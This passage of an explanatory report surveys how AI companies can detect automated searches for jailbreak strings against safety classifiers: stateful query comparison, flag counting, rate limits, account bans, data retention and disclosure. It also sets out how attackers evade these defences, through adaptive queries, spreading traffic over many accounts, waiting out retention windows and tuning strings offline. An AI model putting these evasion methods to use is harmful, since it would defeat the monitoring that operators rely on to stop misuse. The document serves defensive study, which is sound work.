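UK AISI expects that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough to stop such a search. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns in the combined traffic from many interactions. The search would be easy to detect this way because it triggers many flags. AISI ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans, so the test measured the classifiers without account enforcement. AISI notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Both companies reproduced the attack and built mitigations, which AISI was still helping to test when it published.

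### Comparing new queries with stored ones

Most measurements of stateful detection come from image classifiers, where a black-box attacker sends many slightly altered copies of a picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each account's recent queries and checking new ones against them. A neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. If e(q) is the list for a new query q, and q_1 to q_50 are the most similar stored queries, the system computes

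d(q) = [distance(e(q), e(q_1)) + … + distance(e(q), e(q_50))] / 50

and reports an attack if d(q) is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. After a detection, the system clears the stored queries and can ban the account.

Two standard attacks, allowed to continue after the first detection, eventually succeeded every time. One triggered an average of 6,377 detections in 325,200 queries, and the other 288 in 14,720. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, the fastest possible for a system that needs 50 stored queries to compare. If the attacker loses an account with every detection, altering a single image would take hundreds or thousands of accounts. An adaptive attack that disguised its queries succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 detections on average.

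Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers could keep opening accounts, so their system, *Blacklight*, checks each query against earlier queries from all users. It converts each image into a set of hashes, short codes that are hard to turn back into the image, and rejects a query if enough of its hashes match those of an earlier one. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. Rejecting every detected query reduced the attack success rate to 0%, whereas attackers who continued after detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' defence.

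Blacklight's result did not hold up against stronger adaptive attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four stateful defences, including these two, and raised attack success against the best of them from nearly 0% to almost 100%. Every rejection or ban helps the attacker learn which queries the defence treats as similar. Chen and colleagues had suggested hiding some of this information by delaying bans, which in one version would allow the attacker about 10% more queries. A system that rejects each suspicious query immediately can't do this. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) responded to the adaptive attacks by judging the pattern among many queries instead of comparing them in pairs.

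A stricter similarity rule also causes more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a CCTV camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. A company that sends the same long instructions with every customer's question could also trigger false alarms in a text monitor. Li and colleagues left text to future work, so their detection rates may not apply to searches for noise prefixes.

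### Counting flags and limiting rates

An operator can also count how often the classifier flags each account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers should measure a black-box attack's cost as

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

A flagged query can lead to a suspended account, so it may be far worse for the attacker than an unflagged one. In existing attacks on an image classifier, 50% to 84% of queries would have been flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues designed stealthier attacks that reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the stealthiest version of one type needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are more than enough to alert a defender.

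An invented example shows how a threshold could separate a search from ordinary use. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary user's requests but 5% of a biologist's, because the biologist's work is close to the forbidden topics. A search has half its requests flagged. The table treats each flag as independent:

| Account | Requests per day | Average flags per day | Chance of at least 5 flags | Chance of at least 30 flags |
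|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 200 | 0.2 | about 2 in a million | practically zero |
| Biologist | 200 | 10 | 97% | less than 1 in a million |
| Search | 10,000 | 5,000 | practically certain | practically certain |

A threshold of five flags a day would catch the search after about ten requests, but it would also catch the biologist almost every day. A threshold of 30 would spare the biologist and still catch the search after about 60 requests. In practice, flags are not independent, because a biologist working on one sensitive question could trigger many in an afternoon. The operator might therefore send accounts with many flags to a human reviewer or check whether the flagged requests are near-copies of one another.

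If the search needed 660,000 requests and the operator banned each account at its 30th flag, the attacker would use up 11,000 accounts. If the attacker reduced flags by a factor of 7.3, the best result in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the search would still use up about 1,500 accounts, assuming the number of requests stayed the same.

Counting flagged requests misses those that narrowly pass. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a method that instead looks for accounts with many queries near the classifier's decision boundary, where two labels have almost equal probabilities. An operator can do this even if the service hides the scores from users.

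Rate limits slow the search whether or not the classifier flags anything. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, sending 660,000 requests would take 660 days from one account but less than a week from 100 accounts.

### Account enforcement in practice

OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes a system of this kind, which sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Businesses can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI may also delay replies to a suspicious user while it runs more checks.

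OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious cybersecurity activity can lead to a temporary loss of access, but that the system may sometimes flag legitimate security work. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how many accounts, if any, were used to search for optimised strings.

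An automated search can finish before a warning period ends. AISI dates its GPT-5 test to two days in November. If it made all 800,000 queries on those days, an attacker working at the same speed would finish within a seven-day warning period. OpenAI blocks an individual user's identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, which could interrupt the search sooner.

### Traffic spread over many accounts

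The calculations above assume that the operator can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where it can't. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, sends them from different identities and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) had found stateful defences promising against such attacks.

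Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 tasks. Each policy could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. Learning which requests passed helped the attacker greatly, raising the success rate from 47.2% to 99.4% in one comparison. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

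A search for a noise prefix should be easier to detect than a decomposition attack. Many of its requests are harmful enough to be flagged, and they resemble one another, so comparing the content of stored requests across accounts could link them. But Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can learn to avoid a similarity check, and spreading the requests over many accounts would keep each account's flag count low.

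Monitoring a conversation over time does not help if each step looks harmless. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that added up signs of harm across each conversation caught only about 12% of successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15% of the other conversations. Those attacks used ordinary language, built up gradually, and did not produce the repeated flags that reveal a black-box search.

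### Privacy and delay

Stateful detection requires the operator to keep some record of what users send, and keeping it longer slows the attack. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker with one account who waits for stored queries to expire whenever the next query would trigger a detection. If the system keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise cause 97 detections takes more than a year. If it keeps them for one hour, the attack takes about four days.

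Many businesses instead want zero data retention, in which the AI company discards prompts and replies after processing them. Anthropic requires a period of retention for its most capable models because, it says, some misuse is detectable only across many requests. OpenAI acknowledged the same difficulty in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), since its existing safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately. It previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that this system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or replies.

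Anthropic later announced that business customers could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts then go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer has to investigate them. This could work well when an employee or outsider misuses a company's account, but less well if the customer is the attacker. Monitoring each customer's data separately could also miss a search spread across several customers.

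Reviewing stored traffic can reveal misuse that automatic checks missed, but only after the user has received the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 30 days of activity had found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts. Anthropic blocked multiple accounts but could not be certain whether the users intended harm (Scripps News, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

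### Strings developed offline

An attacker can avoid the monitored service during the search by tuning a string on an open-weight model and relying on transfer. The operator sees nothing until the attacker uses the string. Chen and colleagues stated that their method could not detect such attacks, and combined it with a classifier trained on attacks made against other models. This cut the success rate of one transferred image attack from 74% to 14% and of another from 59% to 16%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

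Detecting a finished string from its effect on a classifier's scores is also difficult. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) ran 22 successful GCG strings through four classifiers and monitored the scores for unusual changes. The monitor did not reliably detect the strings on any classifier with windows of 200 requests and calibrated thresholds. The sample is too small to estimate a general detection rate.

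Attack strings developed on other models have mostly transferred poorly to commercial models in recent tests, so an attacker may have to try many strings on the real service, which leaves evidence. Once the operator has identified a universal string, it can also search for exact copies across accounts and in any traffic it has kept, which makes the string easier to trace if several people reuse it unchanged.

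### Layered safeguards, bug bounties and disclosure

AISI recommends several layers of defence so that one failure does not expose the whole system. Its search targeted only the classifiers, and the researchers got past the main model's refusals with a simple human-written jailbreak. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. The main model's refusals therefore added little protection in this test. Account monitoring might have stopped the search early, but the researchers were exempt from it.

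In one seven-day bug bounty programme, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the constitutional classifiers, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four of them obtained harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one did so with a fully universal jailbreak. Anthropic confirmed that AISI's prefix would also have met the programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. AISI adds that its method took months to develop, while the classifiers are designed to resist less skilled attackers who can send fewer queries.

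Testers who are exempt from bans can measure a classifier's weaknesses thoroughly, but they need a separate test on ordinary accounts to find out whether monitoring would catch them.

AISI told both companies about its findings at least six weeks before publication. It withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help, so the omissions probably slow imitators but don't stop a determined team. Advance notice usually gives software developers time to fix a particular flaw, but AISI considers its search a general method that no single patch can block, so the notice was more useful as time to build monitoring.

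AISI has also worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting software disclosure practices to AI safeguards, in *From bugs to bypasses*. People can still disagree about how serious a flaw is after it has been disclosed privately, as they did over Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak and that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive reportedly also discussed it with US officials.
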